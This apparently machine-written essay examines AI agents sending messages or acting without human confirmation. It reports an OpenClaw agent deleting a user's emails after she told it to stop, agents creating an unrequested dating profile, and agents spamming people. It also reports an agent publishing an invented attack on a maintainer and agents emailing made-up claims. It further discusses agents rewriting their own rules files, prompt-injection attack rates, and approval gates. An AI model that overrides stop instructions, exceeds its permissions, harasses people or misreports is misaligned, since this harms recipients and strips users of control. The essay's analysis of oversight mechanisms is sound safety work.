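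Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails. In the AI Incident Database, a public register of reported AI failures, *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes an exchange in which the agent admitted that it had violated her instruction. The agent also saved a new rule to show a plan and get explicit approval before carrying it out.

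Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long session approaches that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Yue said this process, called compaction, lost her original instruction. When someone asked whether she had been testing the agent's limits on purpose, she called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

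The story rests on Yue's account. The screenshot supports what she said about the commands and the attempts to stop them, but no outside party appears to have examined the session and confirmed the cause. Another user suspected that instructions to "be proactive" in OpenClaw's files had encouraged the agent. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

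Her explanation fits the deletions well. The agent was already archiving email in other accounts, so a summary that kept that job but dropped the exception would give it a reason to clear this inbox too. The explanation doesn't account for why the agent carried on after 6:01. Her messages telling it to stop were new, and OpenClaw normally leaves the most recent part of a conversation intact when it condenses the rest. Perhaps the model hadn't received them yet because they were queued while the agent finished a long run of commands. If that guess is right, people can't rely on a text message to stop an agent immediately.

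The agent was also deleting emails, not sending them. The command in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where people can usually recover them for a while, though Windows Central does not report whether Yue did. If the agent had been replying to emails instead, the run to the Mac mini would have stopped only the replies it hadn't yet sent.

### How an instruction disappears

VelvetShark, who helps maintain OpenClaw's code, explains the mechanism in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*. In the example, the model's working space holds 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), shared by the rules files, the conversation, the emails the agent opens and the results of its commands. OpenClaw reloads the rules files from disk on every turn, so they survive condensing. The latest 20,000 or so tokens of conversation also survive. Everything older becomes a summary, which may omit an instruction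 the user typed at the start.

OpenClaw tries to prevent this with a silent step shortly before it condenses the conversation, in which the model saves anything important to a file. By default, this step runs at 176,000 tokens, which is the full 200,000 minus a reserve of 20,000 and a margin of 4,000. VelvetShark warns that one large result, such as a long web page, can overflow the space before the model has saved anything. The recommended fix is to raise the reserve to 40,000, which moves the step to 156,000 tokens. The model still has to judge which instructions are worth saving.

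Suppose a user tells OpenClaw to draft a reply to every email in an inbox but not to send any until told. The rules and other fixed text take up 10,000 tokens, reading and answering each email takes another 1,000, and OpenClaw condenses the session when it reaches 180,000 tokens. A second user gives the same task to an agent whose software holds every send for approval.

| Point in the job | Tokens in use | Instruction typed in the chat | Gate on the send function |
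|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives the task | 10,000 | Present in full | On |
| 30 replies drafted | 40,000 | Present in full | On |
| 170 replies drafted | 180,000 | Present in full, but condensing begins | On |
| Condensing ends | About 32,000 | Gone, unless the summary kept it | On |
| The model tries to send the first reply | About 33,000 | The reply goes out | OpenClaw holds the reply and asks the user |

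After condensing, the model has a summary of perhaps 2,000 tokens and the last 20 or so emails. If the summary records only that the user wants the inbox answered and that 170 drafts are ready, the model can reasonably send them without disobeying any instruction it still has. In the second user's case, the model makes the same mistake, but the program that runs the send function checks a setting stored outside the conversation, which no summary can change.

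Summaries often keep instructions like this, so the agent won't fail every time. But a small test can't show how often it will. An inbox of 30 emails reaches 40,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the length at which OpenClaw starts condensing a session, so a user could run that test a hundred times without any condensing. Yue's weeks with the test inbox showed that the agent followed the instruction while it was still in its context.

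### Rules in a file and gates in the software

VelvetShark's first piece of advice is to put lasting rules in a file, which keeps condensing from removing them, but a model can still break a rule it has. Operator, whose instructions always required it to confirm, asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. If an assistant asked that reliably before each send, and each send were independent of the others, it would have about a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of asking before every one of ten emails. Newer models probably do better, but the chance of asking every time still falls with each message.

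*Agents Unleashed* notes that the agent can also edit OpenClaw's rules files. After the damage, Yue's agent wrote itself a rule that made it more careful, but a hidden instruction in an incoming email might lead it to write a rule that loosens its limits.

The July template told the agent not to run destructive commands without asking. If Yue's files already contained that line in February, it should have survived condensing, so either the agent broke the rule or the model did not count a move to the trash as destructive. The same template recommends the trash over permanent deletion because people can recover trashed items.

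VelvetShark's guide warns that all such measures are limited because "Prompts aren't enforcement," and recommends tool restrictions and permission gates for real safety. OpenClaw has both, although its approval prompts mainly cover shell commands. Those prompts still matter for email, because Yue's agent was working on her Gmail account through shell commands.

OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes three ways to handle a command that isn't on the user's permitted list. In the strictest, OpenClaw stops and waits for a person. In "YOLO" mode, it runs everything without asking. The newer auto mode passes the command to a reviewer model, which may allow a single low-risk run and sends anything doubtful to the user. OpenClaw made auto mode optional at launch and said it was "not changing the default today." The post doesn't name that default, but it presents auto mode as a possible safer default,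 which strongly suggests that OpenClaw ran commands without prompts unless the user chose otherwise.

With the strictest setting and only searches on the permitted list, a command like the one that emptied Yue's inbox would have waited for an answer, no matter what the summary had left out. Auto mode is harder to predict. The reviewer model receives the command, its folder and some technical details, but OpenClaw doesn't list the conversation among its inputs. The reviewer couldn't have known that Yue had forbidden any action, though it might have judged a mass deletion too risky to allow.

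Some features of OpenClaw's prompts would suit a send confirmation. The prompts can appear in Slack, Telegram or iMessage, so a user can answer from a phone. Approval for a single run covers that exact request, and on a connected remote machine OpenClaw rejects the command if anything in it changes after approval. According to OpenClaw's *Approvals*, if no app is available to show the prompt, OpenClaw refuses the command unless the user has configured something else.

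OpenClaw's standing permissions are also much narrower than those of Claude or Mistral. "Allow always" covers only the exact same command, run from the same folder. An email command that contains the recipient and the text would need fresh approval for every new message. If the command reads its text from a file, though, its wording could stay the same while the message changed, and one approval might cover every later email to that recipient. A user who tires of the prompts can turn them off on a machine with one short command.

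A gate also has to cover every way an agent can send a message. The example settings in OpenClaw's guide for organisations block the web browser but allow both the messaging function and shell commands. With those settings, only the written rule would stop an agent from emailing a customer without approval, unless the organisation had limited the account. For the first stage, the guide includes such a limit, a Google permission that lets the agent read Gmail and nothing else.

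*OpenClaw my automation setup*, a personal account by KrauseFx, describes a similar setup. The agent reads only emails that the user has labelled "Travel", and the mail service, Fastmail, offers a key that allows reading but not sending. The agent therefore can't send an unexpected email to an airline, but it still posts useful trip updates to the family's Telegram group. Since Fastmail enforces the limit, it would hold even if OpenClaw's own settings were wrong.

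### Five hundred iMessages

Some OpenClaw agents contacted people unprompted. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set one up at the end of January 2026 and first used it to send himself a news summary at 5:30 each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts at random, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

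*OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), The Star's reprint of the full Bloomberg story, gives Boyd's account of what happened but not the text of the messages, the number of contacts who received them, or a technical cause. Boyd rewrote parts of the program to add his own security fixes and told Bloomberg, "I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous."

Release notes that OpenClaw (2026) published later in February describe a related fault. Until then, OpenClaw by default sent the results of its background checks to the last destination it had used, and the notes mention "spam" reaching Discord and direct messages. The new default was to send the results nowhere unless the user asked. The old default may have contributed to Boyd's flood of messages, but it probably wasn't the whole cause. At one check every 30 minutes and one message per check, sending 500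 messages would take more than ten days, and Bloomberg published the story on 4 February.

A confirmation before each message would have stopped the flood at the first one. Nylas's hourly cap for email, a much cruder measure, would have limited it by pausing the agent after 50 messages, or after five on its first day.

Steinberger told Bloomberg that OpenClaw was unfinished, that the main security breaches came from users who hadn't read its guidelines, and that he had made it for "tech savvy people" who understand the risks. Boyd writes software for a living, and Yue works on AI safety at Meta. If they couldn't keep the agent under control, informing users better is unlikely to be enough.

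The defence also leaves out people who never installed the program and so had no guidelines to read, such as Boyd's contacts or the volunteer programmer whom another OpenClaw agent attacked on its blog that month.

### The dating profile

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to explore what his OpenClaw agent could do, so he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "and other platforms". According to *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report published in The Star, the agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening potential dates.

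Luo said he was looking for love but hadn't told the agent to create the profile, and that it didn't show who he really was. The agent wrote that he would build you a custom AI tool and then take you on a midnight ride to see the city lights. He had no matches when AFP spoke to him. AFP does not report that the agent wrote to anyone in his name, so the confirmed result is a public profile that other people could read before he had.

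Under the July wording of OpenClaw's template, the agent should have asked Luo before publishing anything. The October wording lets it post freely whenever the user has requested it, and Luo had asked it to join other platforms, which would include a dating site. He would almost certainly have said no to a profile he didn't recognise, but an agent that took his words literally would have had no reason to ask.

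AFP also found a profile on the site that used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, under the name "June Wu". It had nine matches and was the third most wanted on the site. Chong had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. She said she felt "very vulnerable" and wanted the profile taken down. Neither the site nor Nectar AI, the company behind it, had responded to AFP.

Chong's case looks similar to Luo's but probably had a different cause. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that someone had likely linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photographs, since the site only lets agents swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, a confirmation step would not have helped Chong, because the request would have gone to the person who stole her pictures.

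## Unsupervised messages and the people who received them

June Chong had no AI agent, so she couldn't have kept her photographs off the dating site by changing a setting. People who receive an agent's emails are in a similar position, because a send confirmation appears on the sender's screen and the recipient has no say in whether the sender reads it or turns it off. In two cases, both the recipients and the people running the agents have described what happened.

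### Thank-you emails from the AI Village

On Christmas Day 2025, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and sent an email thanking Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, for his contributions to computing. The agent belonged to the AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives a group of agents their own computers and Gmail accounts, sets them a goal and lets the public watch.

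That week's goal was to do random acts of kindness. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page on the episode, reproduces the opening message. Sage told its ten agents to do as many as they could, and to count an act only once the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The approval the agents needed therefore came from the recipient, after the message had arrived.

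Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used data that the project's website loads to reconstruct how the email was sent. At 18:37 UTC the agent had found Pike's address, using a trick that reveals the email address behind a code change on GitHub, and typed it into Gmail. Two minutes later it had added a subject line, and by 18:42 it had typed six paragraphs. The finished email sat in the compose window for about a minute, when a send confirmation would have shown it to someone. The agent then clicked Send and verified that the count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. Nothing in the published log suggests that it considered whether Pike would want the email.

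The email was polite, had no obvious errors about Pike's career, and ended with a notice that an AI system had sent it. Pike responded on Bluesky with obscenities about the AI industry and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

Others also objected. Dan Abramov, a software developer, told the agents that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for proof that they had discussed it. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop." The agents probably read both complaints the day after Christmas. AI Digest's summary dates the complaints to 18:10 on Christmas Day, half an hour before the email to Pike, which would mean that the agent kept sending emails after people had told it to stop. But a Claude model wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies, and the log shows that the email to van Rossum was sent at 18:28, after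 his supposed complaint.

By the end of Christmas Day, the agents had counted 157 acts. According to the summary, they had received one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

Only Sage could have stopped the emails, because it had closed the agents' group chat to viewers months earlier. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that staff usually send the agents an opening message and perhaps one to four more in a week, because they want to see what the agents do without help. Reading 157 messages at 15 seconds each would have taken about 39 minutes and cost $39 at the $60 an hour used earlier. By mid-2026 the project was spending about $10,000 a month on computing, so Sage can hardly have skipped a review to save staff time.

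Sage had also had a warning in AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published that November, which describes how four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. Heifer International had declined to use the agents' tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, but the agents later wrote to other charities that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

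The November post discusses whether the agents were lying. Willison thought this missed the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes and the fault was in letting them write to strangers without human review. Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, replied that Sage should probably have changed the agents' instructions sooner, but he thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time.

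A reviewer would probably have caught the claims about Heifer, since the rejection was in the agents' inboxes. Review might not have stopped the email to Pike. Binksmith said that people had reacted more negatively than he and his colleagues would have predicted, so if he had seen the draft at 18:42, he might well have approved it. It would also have passed Mistral's check of recipient, subject, content and destination. But someone approving every email would at least have noticed how many there were, and might have questioned sending so many thank-you messages to famous programmers.

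On 26 December Sage told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. It soon extended the ban to GitHub comments and code proposals, because the agents had started preparing contributions to other people's software instead. By June 2026 Sage had replaced the ban with a confirmation step. Before contacting a real person, an agent submits the recipient and the text, and staff approve the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated or ignored that value. Replies to people who wrote first are exempt.

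That question is better than the ones vendors suggest to their users because it is about the recipient. The step still depends on the agent submitting its message, since Sage tells agents to ask but does not lock the Send button. Willison first thought Sage should disable the accounts, then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could register for webmail elsewhere.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

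Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code in February 2026, and that he rejected it as a matter of routine. The project requires a human who understands the code to vouch for each contribution, and Shambaugh had reserved this task for beginners to learn on.

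The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh, who had refused its code, as Willison (2026) noted that week. In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent said that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It used his past contributions to call him a hypocrite and presented invented details as fact. Matplotlib's rules required a person to approve the agent's code, but the agent could publish the post without anyone's approval.

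Shambaugh answered in the project's discussion thread and spent hours that day writing his own account. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had linked to its post rather than to his. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article that quoted him saying things he had never said. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations. The agent posted an apology, but its original post stayed up.

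The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator says they set up an OpenClaw agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, sent it replies of five to ten words, and did not read the blog post before it was published. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The statement also includes "I did tell it what to say", which is almost certainly a slip, because the phrases before and after it are denials.

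The operator had told the agent to blog often so that they could read about its work there instead of getting messages from it. The operator took the complaint about interruptions from earlier sections to its conclusion by replacing approval beforehand with reading afterwards. The blog was public, and Shambaugh's name was in the headline of a post.

None of this is certain, because the operator is anonymous and has published no complete logs. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is that the agent worked on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. That makes it likely that a program was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it a message at any point.

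A confirmation step could have helped only if the operator had not ordered the attack. In Yan's experiment, 27 of 34 people refused an unrequested public post. If this operator had been as careful, confirmation would have had about a 60% chance of stopping the attack (0.75 × 27/34). At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the chance would have been about 10%. The lower figure may be more accurate for someone who had already told the agent not to ask. The operator had also asked for frequent blog posts, so an agent following OpenClaw's October template could have treated this post as requested.

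After the agent reported the negative feedback, the operator told it to "act more professional" and kept it running for six days after the post. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account then became inactive on GitHub.

In the earlier formula for when a review is worthwhile, H is the harm a bad message does to the user. In these two cases, almost all the harm fell on somebody else. H is close to zero for an anonymous operator whose agent writes under an invented name, so even a two-second review isn't worthwhile to them. Shambaugh was left with at least several hours of work and a lasting public accusation. If H had included the recipient's losses, spending a few minutes reading the post first would easily have been worthwhile. Users who send from their own address have more to lose, but they too will tend to undercount the recipient's time and annoyance.

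### How recipients judge the sender

Pike and Shambaugh both knew that they were dealing with an AI. When an assistant sends from the user's own Gmail account, recipients get no warning that an AI is involved and may realize it only later. Jones (2026), in *my bot pen pal*, describes noticing that the longest and most thoughtful replies to a newsletter came from someone called Hector, seconds after each issue went out. A search for Hector's address led to a service whose AI agents answer email.

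*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) warns that readers may credit a text to a person, then think less of that person when they learn AI was involved. Schilke and Reimann tested the effect of disclosure in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, published in 2025. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting data. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), people consistently trusted individuals and organisations less if they disclosed using AI. The drop was smaller among people who liked AI or thought it accurate.

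*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that participants trusted AI users less because they saw the use of AI as less legitimate, whether or not they had already suspected it. Better writing doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a study by Rae, also described in *LLM or Human?*, people trusted a text equally with or without an AI label, but they thought its creator less qualified and less hard-working when it was labeled.

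Recipients may also judge a sender's character from an email. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) used hypothetical scenarios to test how an AI label affects such judgements. Participants read a message that either apologised or blamed someone, with or without the label, and estimated how likely it was to come from a warm person and from a cold one. They learned less about the sender's character from messages with the label.

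An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a recipient thinks a colleague is equally likely to be warm or cold, and that a warm person is four times as likely to write a particular apology. After reading the apology, the recipient should be 80% confident that the colleague is warm. If an AI label cuts the ratio from 4 to 1.5, that confidence should fall to 60%. If the assistant sent the apology without the colleague seeing it, a cold person's assistant would have sent the same words, so the ratio is 1 and the confidence should stay at 50%.

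By the same reasoning, labeling a rude message as AI-written should soften it, because the message becomes weaker evidence that the sender is unkind. A user whose assistant has sent something curt might repair some of the damage by admitting that they didn't write it, but they would also be admitting that they didn't read it, which may be worse. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites experiments in which recipients took a sender's use of AI as a sign of low effort and insincerity. It also reports that people who use AI writing tools find them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they are close to, so the risk is probably smaller for a reply to a supplier than for a note to a grieving friend.

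As these papers describe them, the experiments vary whether recipients are told that AI helped with a text, but not whether a person read it before it was sent. The earlier experiment, in which an agent asked about every message, some messages or none, did vary that, but it measured the trust of the agent's users, not the recipients.

Recipients may not care whether a user checked a message before it was sent. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites a study by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people doubt headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true or human-written ones, because they assume that AI did everything. If email recipients make the same assumption, they will doubt a user who checks every word as much as one who checks nothing. Confirmation would still protect the careful user from mistakes.

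Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing people the same reply from a supplier. They could tell one group that the supplier wrote it, another that an assistant drafted it and the supplier approved it, and a third that the assistant sent it without the supplier reading it. Half of each group could get a version with a wrong number, to see whether people forgive a mistake more easily when they think a person read the message before it was sent.

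The existing experiments also explain little of Pike's anger. They measure trust in a person who used AI, but the email to Pike had no human sender whose warmth he could judge. Willison pointed out that the email's signature, "Claude Opus 4.5", led some people to blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the project.

### How often it happens

Sage set up the AI Village to observe agents, and Rathbun's operator called theirs a "social experiment", so neither case involves an ordinary user whose assistant answered their mail. Boyd's iMessages, Luo's dating profile and the unverified email to the FBI bring the total to only a handful of public cases, most of which involve people trying out what an agent would do.

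Whether a case becomes public also depends on who received the message. Pike is famous among programmers, so his post became news. Shambaugh recognised at once that the author was an agent, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and had time to publish a reply the same day. He calls himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target" and expects the next thousand people to be less ready. Someone without an audience who got a strange email would probably delete it.

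Registers of AI failures can't correct for this, because they collect what others have already published. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) copies one of Shambaugh's own posts under a title that includes the word "Allegedly". A lost client is unlikely to appear in any register, because the client stops replying and a user who never read the offending email is unlikely to work out why.

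Several recipients have described milder cases. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, JayJay describes leaving a comment about a database product in August and receiving two cold emails, one offering competitor research and the other criticising the product's prices. Both agents volunteered that they were AI. The security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails he had received from agents. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, he writes that one agent introduced itself as an autonomous Claude instance with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10.

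Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a "sharp increase" in promotional emails that seem to come from asking an AI to find 500 people and write to each of them from the user's account. Sloan finds them worse than ordinary bulk mail because they feign personal interest. This is the closest thing to evidence of a trend, but Sloan describes only one inbox, gives no count, and is guessing at the prompt. Some of the senders may have read and approved every email.

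Even a complete list of public cases wouldn't show how often unsupervised messages go wrong. Calculating that rate also requires the share of harmful messages that are publicly reported and the total number of unsupervised sends, which no vendor appears to publish. The table shows what a hypothetical ten public cases in a year could mean.

| Share of harmful messages that become public | Harmful messages in total | Rate if assistants sent 100,000 messages unsupervised | Rate if they sent 10 million |
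|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% |

The same ten cases are consistent with a rate of one in 100,000 or one in ten, so people who think auto-send is safe and people who think it is reckless can both cite them.

The AI Village emails show that agents have written to strangers with nobody reading the messages first, and that some recipients were angry about it. In Shambaugh's case, probably nobody read the attack before the agent published it, but this has not been proven. Neither case can show whether the replies that Claude or ChatGPT sends for ordinary users cause trouble more often than replies people write themselves. The public cases together also can't show whether the problem grew during 2026, because journalists were paying more attention too.

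Vendors could measure the rate of harmful messages without waiting for complaints. A company whose assistant sends a million messages a month without approval could hold back a random 1% and ask the user to send, edit or cancel each one. If users corrected or cancelled 50 harmful messages out of those 10,000, the estimated rate would be 0.5%, give or take about 0.14 percentage points. The true rate would be higher because users miss some harmful messages. If they caught 45%, the catch rate for Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt, the true rate would be about 1.1%.

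## Does competition remove the confirmation?

No vendor appears to publish how often its assistant sends a harmful message, so customers can't compare products on that, but they can easily compare how often each one asks before sending. The case for blaming competition is that users notice every prompt but rarely learn of a bad send, so an assistant that asks less seems faster. Rival vendors lose customers to it, or fear that they will, and make their own assistants ask less too. Eventually most assistants send without asking by default, whether or not anyone has shown that this is safe.

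### What would have to be true

For competition to remove the confirmation, users would have to notice the prompts much more than the mistakes. Suppose someone tries an assistant for ten working days and it sends five messages a day. At 15 seconds each, the 50 prompts take about 12 minutes. If one draft in 200 is harmful, the chance that none of the 50 is harmful is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. If users learn of only one in five harmful messages that are sent, the chance of noticing nothing wrong rises to about 95%. These rates are guesses, but if they are roughly right, nearly everyone who tries the assistant will experience the prompts only as a delay.

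The time saved would also have to be large enough to affect which product people choose. The most direct claim of this kind is Anthropic's 25% figure for pull requests, which compares customers who use auto mode with those who don't. The most productive programmers may have adopted auto mode first, which would create a gap even if the mode had no effect. More pull requests also may not mean more useful work.

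Removing the confirmation saves less time in email than in coding, since approving 40 messages a day at 15 seconds each takes only about 2% of an eight-hour day. Competition should therefore put more pressure on coding tools than on email assistants to remove it, except where the user is away and one prompt can hold up a job all night.

Customers would then have to choose between assistants by how often each one asks for confirmation. Reviewers have so far paid more attention to whether an assistant can send at all. TechRadar's *Envié un correo electrónico sin abrir Gmail*, the Spanish version of Barlow's June test of ChatGPT, calls the ability to send email notable because not every assistant had it. Gemini, Google's assistant, told Barlow that it couldn't send messages. He didn't complain about having to approve ChatGPT's draft.

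Finally, competition would have to push vendors to turn off confirmation by default, when they could instead add a switch that lets users turn it off. A switch satisfies impatient users, who are the most likely to leave, and keeps the confirmation for everyone else. ChatGPT's "Allow all actions" works roughly like this. A vendor would need to change the default only if new users judged the product before they found the switch.

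If all of this holds, users may still be better off without confirmation. Take 1,000 users who each send 100 messages a month, with the same 15-second review at $60 an hour. Confirmation costs them $25,000 a month in time. With one harmful draft in 200 and a 45% catch rate, it stops 225 harmful messages a month. Suppose each would have cost the user $50 and the recipient $100. Dropping confirmation then saves users $25,000 and costs them $11,250, so they would be right to prefer a vendor that drops it. Recipients lose $22,500, which makes the overall result a loss of $8,750. With these invented figures, competition benefits users at the expense of recipients, who have no say in the choice of assistant.

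### Sending defaults over time

Google announced Gemini Spark, an always-on personal agent, in May 2026. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) says Spark is designed to ask before high-stakes actions "like spending money or sending emails." Google planned to release it at first only to trusted testers and US subscribers to its Ultra plan, which may explain why ordinary Gemini still told TechRadar's reviewer in June that it couldn't send.

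Google made the same promise about email in July in *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), which announced the agent for Pro subscribers in Australia. In August, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* still listed "sending communications" among the actions that Gemini was designed to confirm. In October, Li's *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (2026) reported that Google was merging Spark with the main Gemini chat. On 17 November, Woodward's *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) announced that the feature, now called Tasks, was free in six countries. Users can tell Tasks to send emails, but they first have to turn on the connection to Gmail, which is off by default (Google, *Meet Tasks in Gemini*).

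Google probably kept the confirmation before sending email when it made Tasks free. UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*, which relays a report by The Verge, says that Gemini asks permission before sensitive actions and gives purchases as the example. In May, Google had grouped sending emails with spending money, and nothing in the November announcements suggests that it separated them.

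Even so, "designed to ask" does not guarantee that Gemini will always ask. On the August help page, Google warned that some tasks "may require your confirmation", and that users who are offline when a scheduled task runs may not be able to stop an unintended action. OpenAI also designed Operator to ask, and it did so in 92% of the cases that needed it. If Gemini relies on its model's judgement in the same way, it will send some emails without asking.

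The option to skip confirmation is older than the current agents. When a user dictates a text to Apple's Siri, it reads the text back and asks whether to send it. Since iOS 16, released in September 2022, users have been able to skip that step by turning on a setting called "Automatically Send Messages", which is off by default. Siri's confirmation mostly guards against mishearing, because the user has already chosen the words. Users have more reason to check a message that the assistant wrote itself.

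The table puts these two beside the products from earlier sections. It assumes a personal account unless it says otherwise.

| Assistant | Can it send? | Does it ask by default? | Can the user switch that off? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in Gmail | Yes, on paid plans | Probably not, unless the automated check flags the message | Yes, but Team and Enterprise owners can require approval | 18 August 2026: sending, with approval. Late October: auto mode due to become the default |
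| ChatGPT | Yes | Probably | Probably, for some apps or accounts | 18 March 2026: sending through Outlook. 5 June: sending from drafts, through Gmail or Outlook |
| Gemini | Yes | Probably | Unclear | May 2026: Spark announced, with a promise to ask. 17 November: free in six countries |
| Siri | Yes, text messages | Yes | Yes | September 2022: option to skip the question |
| OpenClaw | Yes | Only for messages the user didn't request | Yes, by editing its rules | Between 7 July and 12 October 2026: rule loosened for requested messages |
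| Jace | Yes | It saves drafts | Yes, label by label or in a "Flow" | No change known |

Two of the six assistants in the table loosened their defaults, OpenClaw between July and October and Claude at the end of October. The table omits Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's assistant, and including either could change the overall result.

The order of the two changes is very weak evidence that Anthropic followed OpenClaw, since one of them had to come first. OpenClaw loosened its rule even though it is free software with no subscription to sell. Its developers may simply have found it annoying to be asked about an email they had just requested.

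ChatGPT and Gemini seem to have kept asking for confirmation after Claude's change. If competition sets the default, they should follow. But only about a month had passed by the end of November, which is too short to count against the argument. Anthropic took about nine weeks to go from asking in Gmail to announcing that it would mostly stop.

Competition is more clearly linked to the ability to send than to the removal of the confirmation. ChatGPT gained the ability in the spring and Claude in August, and Gemini extended it to free users in November. By August, reviewers and a competitor had pointed to its absence as a weakness. Each vendor introduced sending together with a confirmation.

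Looking only at defaults also leaves out the changes users make later. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks only widen what an agent may do, and that no product they examined has a principled way to narrow it again. If 5% of the remaining users chose "Always allow" for sending each month and nobody went back, about 46% of users would have chosen it after a year (1 − 0.95¹²). Most of the loss of confirmation could therefore happen without any vendor changing its default.

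Gemini can now phone local businesses for users in the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini Tasks diventa gratis* describes it checking the user's calendar and then booking a table or an appointment. The user can approve the purpose of a call in advance but can't read what the assistant will say. A user who approves every email may not realise that a call to the same supplier has no equivalent step.

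### Signs of rivalry

From the start, journalists described Google's agent, Spark, as a response to its rivals. Android Authority's *Gemini's Spark agent has leaked* said it appeared to be "gunning for Claude Cowork's throne" and expected it to complete multi-step tasks without human intervention. Gizmodo presented the launch as Google coming for OpenClaw. TecnoAndroid later judged Spark less capable than Meta's Muse or OpenClaw Hermes, but thought making it free changed its position considerably.

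In the announcements described here, no company gives a rival's default as its reason for asking for confirmation less often, though a company would have little to gain from admitting it.

Google's launch of Spark is evidence against the idea that competition removes the confirmation. Android Authority reported on a leaked welcome screen with a warning that Spark might, in some situations, share sensitive information or make purchases without asking. Google then announced the product with a promise that it would ask first. Both statements can be true, because an agent designed to ask may sometimes act without asking. But Google chose to advertise the asking. If it had believed that users were leaving for assistants that ask less, it would more likely have advertised how little Spark interrupts them.

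Anthropic is the most open about comparing itself with a rival. In the August post that made auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its automated check with Auto-review, the equivalent in OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which ran the same 72 scenarios with hidden instructions ten times on each model.

| Product and model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
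| Claude Code, three Claude models | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, latest Claude models | Approvals bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% (about 42 of 720) |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% (about 137 of 720) |

The comparison favours Anthropic, which paid for it. However, the attackers had optimised their attacks against an earlier Claude model, which if anything should have made the attacks more effective against Claude than against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both products used the same browser connection, built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published, so the Codex results were already out of date.

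OpenAI's check did more work in this test than Anthropic's. It cut successful attacks by about 69%.

The two companies were clearly competing to let programmers work without interruption, and Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing its check uses. But they were also competing on how well the check that replaces the prompt resists attack, which could leave users safer than competing only to show fewer prompts. Nothing comparable exists for email, where customers can count the prompts but have no published test of what the check misses.

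### Other explanations for the change

Anthropic's own explanation is that the prompts catch few problems. If that is the reason, vendors would be likely to drop the prompts people ignore and keep the ones they read, whatever their rivals do. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, so plan approval should last longer.

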